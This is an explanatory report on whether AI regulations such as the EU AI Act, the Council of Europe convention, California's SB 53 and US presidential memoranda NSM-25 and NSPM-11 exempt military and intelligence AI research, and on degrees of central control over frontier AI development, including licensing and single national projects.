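# Exemptions for Government and Military AI Research, and Central Control of AI Development

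## What do "exemption" and "central control" mean here?

Governments that write rules for advanced artificial intelligence have to decide whether those rules apply to their own armed forces and intelligence services. One option is an exemption, or carve-out, which excludes an activity, actor or purpose from rules that would otherwise apply. Another is central control, in which one authority either makes rules that bind every developer of advanced AI or is the only developer the rules permit. The dispute is over state security research, which means AI research and development by or for military, intelligence and other national-security bodies, including their contractors.

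Suppose a state forbids large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, and its signals-intelligence agency, which intercepts and reads communications, asks to do one anyway. Such a request is plausible. Israel's Unit 8200, a military agency of this kind, trained a language model on a vast store of intercepted Palestinian communications, according to a Guardian investigation that the Irish Examiner carried as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. The unit did so because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had refused it direct access to its model, +972 Magazine reported in *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, and because existing models could process formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. American agencies have a similar interest. Language models can synthesise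 thousands of documents and interpret slang and allusion, which the older search tools of the National Security Agency (NSA) cannot do, according to an article in Just Security, a journal of national-security law.

If the legislature grants the request, the agency trains its model where neither the regulator nor any foreign government can see it. If the legislature refuses, the agency gives up the model, and someone has to verify this inside buildings designed to exclude outsiders.

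Two September 2026 bills, H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, present Congress with a version of this choice. They would ban superintelligence, broadly AI that surpasses human cognitive ability, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. The House bill covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Neither bill is law, and both are unlikely to pass, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, states that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. The summary does not mention military or intelligence agencies, so it leaves unclear whether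 "entity" includes the NSA.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the models that qualify change as AI improves. Writers disagree about how to define the frontier. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what a model can do and sets no fixed number. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defines it by the size of the training run, and counts the largest runs so far, which it puts at 10²⁶ operations. The difference matters for secret programmes because someone has to test a model to learn what it can do, whereas outsiders can sometimes estimate the size of a training run from the chips and electricity it uses.

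Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because it is a total rather than a rate, a few chips running for a long time can do as much as many chips running for a short time. A common AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, one chip would take about 79 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand would take about a month.

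A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a reporting duty or a ban. Proposals differ widely on the number. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their own ceiling and less than half the figure in the House bill. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models below any cap. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as large training runs.

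A technology is dual-use when it serves both civilian and military or security purposes. Satellite navigation, for example, guides both delivery vans and missiles. AI is a difficult case because its civilian and military uses often depend on the same skill. A model's ability to find software flaws and write code to exploit them is a reason to restrict it, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that allied defenders will need access to the same capabilities.

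Verification is how parties to a rule or treaty check that others keep it. A tachograph, for example, verifies lorry drivers' hours by recording time at the wheel. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what they compute. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed above, 16 such chips would need almost five years to reach the treaty's ceiling. The parties' intelligence agencies would do much of the work of finding hidden chips, so a signals-intelligence agency would be both part of the inspectorate and a possible violator.

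### Three bases of exemption

An exemption has to be based on a purpose, an actor or a stage of the work. The choice matters because the same model can be exempt on one basis but not another.

The European Union's AI Act defines its exemption by purpose. It excludes systems that a supplier places on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable exemptions across its sample. The word "exclusively" matters because the same model can underlie both exempt and non-exempt systems. Microsoft has built a language model service for American intelligence agencies that runs without an internet connection. It uses GPT-4, which also powered OpenAI's paid public product, as GZERO Media reported in *Tinker Tailor Soldier AI*. If a purpose test like the European one applied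 there, it would exempt the agencies' service but not the public one. The original training run would presumably not be exempt either, since it served more than one purpose. An agency that wanted an exemption for training its own model under such a test would do best to train it solely for national-security use.

An exemption by actor depends instead on who does the work. It might cover a defence ministry, an intelligence service, or the firms that supply them, whatever the model is for. A defence ministry that used a commercial model to schedule dental appointments would be exempt under an actor test but not under a purpose test. Contractors are harder to classify, because a firm may sell the same model to the army and to the public. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), a bill from June, defines a "covered contractor" that supplies frontier models to the Department of Defense. The bill's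 official title refers to "secure and accountable use", so the definition serves to regulate contractors, but a drafter who wanted to exempt them would need a similar definition.

Governments can also apply different rules to different actors without any statute on exemptions. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes how in 2026 the US government sought unfettered use of commercial models for "lawful government purposes", including warfare, while it curtailed access for businesses, governments and individuals abroad. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic, a leading US developer, to deny all foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5.

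Exemption by stage covers research and testing until release, no matter who does them. A commercial laboratory's unreleased prototype with no military customer would qualify on this basis alone. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 has a trigger of this type. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, the order asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, so there is no duty from which to exempt anyone, but a model that its maker never releases still never reaches the point of review. An intelligence agency's in-house model, used only by its own analysts, could therefore go unreviewed indefinitely. The director of the NSA has the final say on which models the order covers. The House bill, by contrast, would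 forbid training, modification and fine-tuning of covered systems during its pause, so it would apply to a prototype from the first day of training.

### Three degrees of central control

The mildest degree of central control is a common set of rules for all developers. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted laws for the most powerful models that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under such rules, each developer still decides whether to train a model, and many developers can compete freely.

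A licensing authority takes over part of that decision. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a company building advanced AI would need a federal charter, would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, and could not release an advanced model without federal approval, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A company that broke the ban could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. Scher and colleagues' treaty also contains a licensing band, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

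A rulebook and a licence are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. The June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, yet Mondaq expects that firms may find participation close to compulsory, because refusing could damage their reputation and draw scrutiny from the security services. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had described the administration's unpublished framework as a "de facto" licensing system.

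The strongest degree of central control is the single project, in which only one organisation may develop AI beyond a set level. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a government could create one by nationalising the existing companies, setting up a new state laboratory, or partnering with private firms. It adds that a successful national project would probably have to absorb friendly developers and block unauthorised ones. Most such plans aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can compete with humans across all cognitive work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leaves open whether a single project is a good idea and says nobody has analysed it in enough detail.

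A single project can also be international. Finke considers one global project that continues while everyone else stays under restriction, and the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is similar. But not every joint laboratory would be a single project in this sense. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory whose member states share costs too large for most of them alone. One version would concentrate much of frontier development in a single institution. Another would only lend computing power to large research projects, and it would have no monopoly because its members could go on training models at home.

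### Why the two ideas are not opposites

Exemption and central control can coexist. Under a national monopoly, the state can be free to develop AI as it chooses while controlling everyone else's development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines an extreme version of that idea, in which the US government has gathered all AGI development into one project under its direct control.

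If the defence ministry runs the project, control at home is about as central as it can get, because no private laboratory may compete and one chain of command is responsible for every large training run. To Beijing, the same project is a state weapons programme that no outsider supervises. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* suggests that China might respond by trying to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan, and might try harder to steal the finished model even if a single project were better guarded. Whether these reactions would outweigh the advantages of one project is uncertain, and the essay leaves the question open. Control is always central within some border, so a programme can be under complete control in its own country and still be wholly exempt from control by anyone outside it.

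Whether the rules bind state programmes is a separate question from how many developers may work at the frontier. Each combination of answers has an example.

| | Many developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules bind state programmes** | The treaty of Scher and colleagues, with one compute ceiling for governments and firms | The global project that Finke considers, with all others under restriction |
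| **State programmes are exempt** | The EU AI Act, with its exclusion for purely military and security systems | The government-run AGI project in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* |

In the upper left, the United States and China would seek assurance that "neither they nor anyone else" is advancing AI capabilities, so an exemption for either country's intelligence agency would defeat the purpose. The upper right counts as binding only if member states also give up the runs their agencies might otherwise do in secret. In the lower right, the state's project is exempt from outside rules even if its own government supervises it strictly.

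Some proposals fit more than one cell. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might grow into something like a world government, that possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic countries to run the project than for any single government to do so. Such a coalition could bind its members' security agencies quite tightly, but a country outside it would still place the project in the lower right cell. This is perhaps why the essay also calls for credible reassurances to outsiders about their sovereignty.

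The lower row is hard to study. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* left defence and national security out of its counts because much of the governance there is set out in unpublished instruments, and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* acknowledges that military uses carry serious risks but covers only non-military ones. An agency that is exempt in law may therefore still have rules, but outsiders will struggle to find out what they are.

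Three tests apply to any choice among the four cells. Enforceability is whether anyone can detect a breach and stop it. Pace is whether the arrangement speeds up or slows down AI development. Legitimacy is whether the people and states that must live with the arrangement have good reason to accept it.

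## Which AI laws exempt military and security work, and how far?

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies and public authorities that supply or use AI in the Union, but Article 2(3) exempts military and security work. The Union amended the Act in July 2026, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still contains the exemption, with its main sentence unchanged from 2024.

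### The wording of Article 2(3)

Article 2(3) begins by excluding areas outside EU law from the Act and preserving member states' competence over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. An intelligence service and a company that runs a surveillance programme for it could therefore both rely on this clause.

The main exemption covers AI systems "where and in so far" someone supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" describes the purpose of a particular supply or use, not the origin of the technology. If an army buys a commercial image-recognition program and uses it unmodified only to find tanks, that use is exempt. The words "in so far" allow the exemption to cover some sales or uses of a system but not others, so a company that sells the same program to hospitals still has to follow the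 Act for those sales.

The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor gets the same treatment as a ministry. But the Act probably still covers a ministry's recruitment software.

A last clause of the Act exempts systems that nobody supplies in the Union but whose output is used there exclusively for military or security purposes. A European intelligence service can thus read reports from an American system without bringing the system's maker under EU rules.

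artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* reproduces the official reasons, which come from one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. For military AI the recital adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework, because it already governs the use of lethal force.

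The argument from international law is weaker for research than for combat. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, list the treaties that would apply, including the 1907 Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions, and point out that tribunals enforce this law years after the event, if at all. These treaties also mainly govern how armed forces fight. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions does require states to review new weapons during development, but a language model that summarises intercepted telephone calls would probably not count as one.

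National law can fill some of the gap left by the AI Act's exemption. Constantino and van der Linden give the example of the Netherlands, where the 2017 statute governing the intelligence service requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. These duties resemble the AI Act's requirements, so the exemption may make little difference there. Constantino and van der Linden doubt that the same holds in states with a record of questionable intelligence practices.

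Recital 24 also limits the exemption. A supplier who offers a system for both an excluded purpose and one that is not excluded, such as law enforcement, has to make it comply with the Act. Anyone who uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police purposes, even temporarily, also has to make it comply. The armed forces' own use stays exempt in both cases.

### What counts as national security?

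The Act defines law enforcement but not national security. This drew complaints even while governments were negotiating the text. The European Commission's original proposal exempted only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the member governments' negotiations in the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise that added national security to the exemption.

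Civil-society groups objected to both terms. In *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which Access Now and European Digital Rights endorsed, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law noted that the EU treaties never define "military purposes" and asked whether a peacekeeping force that used facial recognition on a humanitarian mission would be exempt. It also argued that nobody can identify in advance a technology that serves only national security, since the developer of an investigative tool will not build one version for investigating drug gangs and another for bomb threats. Its main example was Pegasus, spyware nominally meant for national security, which governments allegedly also used for law enforcement and abused.

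The definition of law enforcement adds to the difficulty because it includes protection against "threats to public security". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law cites an argument that an intelligence service could count as a law enforcement authority under such wording. The groups proposed to exempt only military operations under the Union's common foreign and security policy, and to keep national-security uses subject to EU law wherever that law applied. Legislators instead kept national security in the exemption, added defence, and extended the exemption to every type of entity.

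That extension is hard to reconcile with *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a state cannot escape EU law merely because it acts to protect national security. The case concerned telecommunications companies that stored and processed personal data for national-security purposes. As Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the ruling confines the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. When a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies to those obligations.

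The Court also defined national security as covering activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures. The threat has to be more serious and specific than the general risk of crime or disorder. Vogiatzoglou reads this as distinguishing a severe threat that is present or foreseeable from a permanent background risk, which belongs to public security. A judge can apply that test to a particular surveillance order, but it is hardly usable for a developer whose software is about to go on sale.

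Vogiatzoglou writes that Article 2(3) of the AI Act arguably contradicts the ruling, and that the Court's case law ranks above an ordinary regulation such as the Act. Constantino and van der Linden draw the narrower conclusion that the Treaty did not require legislators to exempt security work. The narrower conclusion is easier to defend because the telecommunications companies were already subject to EU data law, and the Court refused to let a state remove them from it, whereas the AI Act never covered the exempt contractor. A contractor also usually sells to an intelligence service by choice, but the ruling concerned obligations imposed by a state. To strike down the words "regardless of the type of entity", the Court would have to hold that the Union may not limit the reach of its own product rules. No such case had reached the Court when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024.

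The ruling has a firmer effect on data. According to Verfassungsblog, EU data-protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when a security service's AI uses personal data that private companies collected, even if the AI Act exempts the system. Suppose a European agency trained a language model on intercepted calls, as Israel's Unit 8200 did. Data-protection law would apply to the training data if the agency got the calls from telephone companies, but if it intercepted them with its own equipment, it could argue that the work was purely governmental. A model that recognises warships in satellite images would need no personal data, and neither the AI Act nor data-protection law would apply to it.

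Governments also have to justify claiming a security exemption from EU law. Article 346, a Treaty provision on the arms trade, lets states depart from EU law to protect their essential security interests. According to a summary of the case law in a Council of the EU legislative text on firearms, a state must show that the departure is necessary and cannot simply invoke those interests. The same approach would help anyone challenging an exempt AI programme, if they knew it existed.

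The European Commission issued guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices in February 2025. In them, it emphasises that authorities should read the exclusions narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines also treat the activities of Europol and of Frontex, the EU's border agency, as covered by the Act, but they add nothing to the Court's case law on the meaning of national security, as Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* notes. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court has the final say, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

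### One vision model, three buyers

Suppose a company builds a vision model for a defence ministry and delivers a finished system that detects people and vehicles in drone footage. It later sells the system to a border agency, and then to a city police force. The system's legal position changes with each user, even if its code stays the same.

| User and purpose | Does the AI Act apply? | Reason |
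|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry, to find enemy positions | No | The purpose is exclusively military, and the company shares the exemption |
| National border agency, to detect crossings | Probably | Border control normally falls under law enforcement or public security, though a government may claim national security |
| Frontex, for the same task | Yes | The Commission's guidelines place its activities within the Act |
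| City police, to follow suspects | Yes | Recital 24 names law enforcement as a purpose outside the exemption |
| Army, using the police version to guard a base | No, for that use | A civilian origin does not matter if the use is exclusively military |

Sales to the national border agency are harder to classify. Verfassungsblog reports that critics fear governments will invoke national security for border management generally. Under the Court's definition, a government would need to point to a serious and specific threat, such as an expected terrorist attack, and routine patrols would not qualify. The company cannot know at the time of sale which of these uses the agency will intend. A cautious company would make the system comply before selling it, because Recital 24 makes suppliers responsible for compliance when their systems serve mixed purposes.

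Once the police buy the system, the company faces the Act's stricter rules. Constantino and van der Linden think that a repurposed military system would probably count as high-risk and so would need a conformity assessment and a CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. If the police used it to identify faces in live footage of public streets, one of the Act's prohibitions would apply. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that member states may permit exceptions by national law. Companies that breach the Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

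According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which include law enforcement. A police force that bought a system for one of these uses in October 2026 would have to comply with the Act's prohibitions immediately, but not yet with the high-risk duties.

Experts disagree about whether a check at the point of resale is good enough. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights argues that it comes too late, because by then regulators cannot fully examine how the developers collected data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that military systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Both could be right,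 because military certification may establish that the system finds vehicles reliably but not that the people in its training footage consented, or that it works equally well on a crowded shopping street.

The transfer from army to police may also go unnoticed. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, has put €18 million into FaRADAI, an AI project whose participants include the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT. HENSOLDT told Besliu that it had not deployed its military sensors or mission computers for civilian purposes. No EU institution has the authority to track such systems after a project ends, so enforcement depends on national authorities and the companies.

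### General-purpose models and work inside the laboratory

The exemption in Article 2(3) covers "AI systems", which the Act distinguishes from general-purpose models, those that can perform many different tasks. A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built on such models.

The distinction matters because the Act places separate duties on providers of models. Providers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the military exemption covers only systems, the supplier of a model for military use might still have these duties. The research exclusions in the same article support this reading because they refer to "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that legislators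 would have named models in the military exemption if they had meant to include them.

A defence ministry that trains a model for its own use probably needs no exemption. The duties for general-purpose models begin only when someone places a model on the market, which requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and the ministry isn't supplying its model to anyone.

A company that trains a model and sells it only to the ministry appears to be supplying it commercially. On a literal reading, the company would therefore have to assess systemic risks, even though any system built on the model would be exempt. The company could argue that the opening clause of Article 2(3) protects national-security competence in general, without mentioning systems. That argument is plausible for a model that an intelligence service commissions, but weaker for one that a company develops on its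 own initiative and then offers to several armies.

The most common case will probably be a company that sells the same model to the public and the armed forces. The public sale brings the model under the Act, and a later military contract does not remove it. The Act does not restrict how the ministry uses the model, but it requires the company to assess systemic risk throughout the model's life. An exempt user can therefore benefit from safety work the company had to do because it sold the model to the public, unless that user asks for a version without the safeguards.

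The EU AI Act also has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product is placed on the market or put into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law still applies. Military and civilian laboratories that trained identical large models would thus have the same research exclusions, though the military laboratory would also have the military exclusion in Article 2(3).

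Companies commonly use a finished commercial model only internally for a while before releasing it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Companies may also keep their best models in-house for longer to speed up their own AI research.

Matteo Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes that the EU AI Act arguably covers a company's internal use of its own AI systems. He relies mainly on the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts the laboratory's training and testing of a system only until staff begin using it for its intended purpose. A company that gave its lawyers an unreleased assistant would have to follow the Act, but one that built an experimental system purely to study how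 such systems learn could still rely on Article 2(6).

The research exception is harder to apply to a system that helps design the next generation of AI, because the company can describe the work as scientific research but is also building a product. Pistillo considers the exception especially complex and the whole question open. The Commission's guidelines have not resolved it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, they count in-house development as a form of "putting into service" but also exclude it from the Act. The Act is also harder to apply to models than to systems, because it covers a model only once it is placed on the market, and internal use involves no market in the ordinary sense.

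Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use matters little for an intelligence agency, because Article 2(3) already exempts the agency's own security uses. It matters more for contractors. If the Act does cover internal use, a defence company that uses an unreleased system across its whole business has to comply, and it can claim the military exemption only for work done exclusively for military or security customers.

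### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the only binding international treaty on AI. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. It also lets a party choose not to apply the convention to national security activities, provided that those activities respect international law, including human rights, and the party's own democratic institutions.

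Negotiators considered a narrower version in December 2023, Constantino and van der Linden report. That draft would have exempted only the protection of "essential" national-security interests, although states would then have argued over what was essential. According to Verfassungsblog, the adopted exemption is especially hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council's best-known treaty, contains no general exclusion for national security. The older treaty still binds its member states, so someone whom an exempt AI system wrongly identified as a terrorist could have a human-rights claim under it, but would first have to find out that an AI system was involved.

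The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is somewhat narrower than the EU's exclusion for research before release, because a harmful test can bring a project back into scope wherever it takes place.

Even without these exclusions, the convention would do little to restrain large training runs. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, it requires parties to manage the risks of AI systems generally but has no provisions on loss of control or on models that help people build biological or nuclear weapons. Eight of the jurisdictions in that survey negotiated or signed the convention, but this gave none of them a duty specific to general-purpose models.

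### How much there is to be exempt from

Five researchers conducted the survey in June and July 2026. It covers the EU and 19 states that host no frontier developer, among them Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The team read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in full, looking for four kinds of provision: systemic-risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions, and reports of serious incidents. They recorded a confirmed absence where a complete search found nothing and an outside expert knew of nothing further.

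That procedure could not be used for defence rules, because many are unpublished. Including them in the counts would have made these governments look less regulated than they may be.

In most of the countries sampled, a military laboratory that trains a large model gains little from an exemption, because a civilian laboratory could do almost the same. Only 22 per cent of the civilian provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide duties in force that require developers to assess risk. The exemption would matter more if a country later adopted strict limits, and by then it might be an established part of the law that security services would defend.

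### China and the American states

China's main rules for generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, reach a similar result without a military exemption. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it to the public. The measures therefore do not limit which models a military laboratory may train or the army may use internally, and they do not cover a private company's unreleased prototype. If a contractor runs a public chatbot and supplies a separate version to the army, the measures cover only the public chatbot.

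California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from "internal use" of those models, so they cannot avoid the duty simply by keeping their best model in-house. Pistillo contrasts this requirement with the EU Act, which never mentions internal models directly.

The Californian law's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from the lawful activity of the federal government. If a federal agency lawfully used a model to attack a foreign power's computers, the developer would not have to count the damage among the risks in its safety framework. The law has no general exemption for companies with federal contracts, although a contract that strictly conflicts with it appears to take precedence. A company that trains a covered model for the Pentagon would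 thus keep its ordinary duties except where the contract made compliance impossible, for instance by classifying information that the law requires it to publish.

Under the Constitution, a state cannot directly regulate a federal agency unless Congress consents, so the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois could not govern a training run that the NSA did itself. States can generally regulate federal contractors through laws that treat them like everyone else and do not conflict with federal law. A developer in New York or Illinois would therefore keep its state duties after winning a federal contract, unless the state's own statute said otherwise. Rules for the agency's own conduct come from Congress and from the president, who issues directives such as the national-security memorandum NSPM-11.

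## What rules apply inside the United States security agencies?

Most rules on how US security agencies build and use AI come from presidential memoranda. These bind officials, but a later president can replace them by signing new ones. President Biden issued NSM-25 in October 2024, and President Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The main text of each is public, so the US public record is unusually full, although each also provides for a classified annex.

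### NSM-25 and its framework

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) concentrated on bringing private models into government with safeguards, and on voluntary testing of those models before release, because recent advances in AI had happened mostly outside government. It also directed the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI when planning new computing facilities.

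The safeguards were in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It applied to AI used as part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes government computer systems for intelligence, secret codes, weapons and military command.

The framework prohibited nine uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to remove humans from a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, or to make the final decision on someone's asylum claim. Other prohibitions were looser than they appear. Agencies could not track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights, so an agency with another reason to track a protester could argue that the ban did not apply. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it.

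A larger group of uses counted as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision with significant risks to safety, rights or national security. Before using software to flag travellers as suspected terrorists, for example, an agency had to test it in realistic conditions and write an assessment showing that it suited the task better than the alternatives. Where practicable, someone not directly involved in developing the software also had to evaluate it. The agency was not supposed to use the software if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

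An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of these steps for up to a year, and renew the waiver. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence community also had to publish the total number of waivers every year. The public could have seen a jump from 5 to 500 waivers in these totals, but not what any waiver was for.

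The framework mostly did not cover research, because a footnote excluded the use of AI for basic or applied research unless the aim was to develop a particular application within the agency. If an NSA team had trained a general model to find out what such models can do, the rules would probably not have applied until the team began to turn the model into a translation tool. Two of the high-impact categories concerned activities close to dangerous research: work on chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone might turn into weapons, and malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight. But the framework set no compute threshold and no limit on a model's general capabilities.

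### NSPM-11, section by section

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) opens with a complaint that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and made the military dependent on single vendors. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Its second section sets out four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

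Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay". Under adaptation, they should normally adjust commercial or open-source AI to their needs. If security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may customise one or "develop AI technologies internally". A signals-intelligence agency with recordings too secret to share with any company could easily meet that condition.

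NSPM-11 sets no limit on the size of an internally developed model and does not require the agency to notify anyone outside the executive branch. It also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The agencies might use these facilities only to run commercial models, but the same chips could train new ones.

Under Assurance, agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no vendor can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is easy to justify for a model that runs on the vendor's own servers, because the vendor could cut off an army's account in the middle of an operation. It is harder to apply to a model that its maker trained before delivery to refuse certain requests, because the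 maker has modified nothing since the sale, but the refusals still prevent some uses. A company that found a dangerous fault in a deployed model would also need government approval before making a material change to fix it.

The accountability pillar forbids the agencies to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since such surveillance was already illegal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. That may be too harsh, because the memorandum's third section orders a new policy for AI in national security systems, which must include reporting requirements and be consistent with the civilian rules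 as far as is appropriate. A strict policy could restore much of what the framework contained.

The third section also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the four pillars. The duty extends to subcontractors. The memorandum does not define such a pattern, but "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal would not be enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the four pillars to become requirements in government contracts. Companies would then agree, when signing, to avoid conduct that could later end their contracts.

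An agency head can keep such a supplier under a waiver of up to one year for purposes such as testing, sharing intelligence on threats, or an urgent operation. The head must report the waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Waivers existed under both presidents, but they released agencies from opposite duties.

| | The 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited uses** | Nine specific uses | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
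| **Checks before use** | Risk assessment, realistic testing and, where practicable, independent evaluation | Rigorous testing, with methods left to later documents |
| **Effect of a waiver** | The agency may skip a safeguard | The agency may keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop |
| **Who learns of a waiver** | Senior officials, and the public through a yearly total | Two presidential assistants |
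| **Research** | Mostly excluded | Internal development permitted, with no limit on scale |

Neither document creates a right that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

### The deadlines and the weapons directive

NSPM-11 set two main deadlines. Officials had until 3 September 2026, 90 days after signature, to produce the new governance policy, the computing plan, the classified annex and a revised directive on autonomous weapons. They had until 3 October to update procurement, form security partnerships with AI companies and submit standard methods for testing AI. The public cannot check all of this, because the annex is classified and officials will publish the testing methods only "where appropriate".

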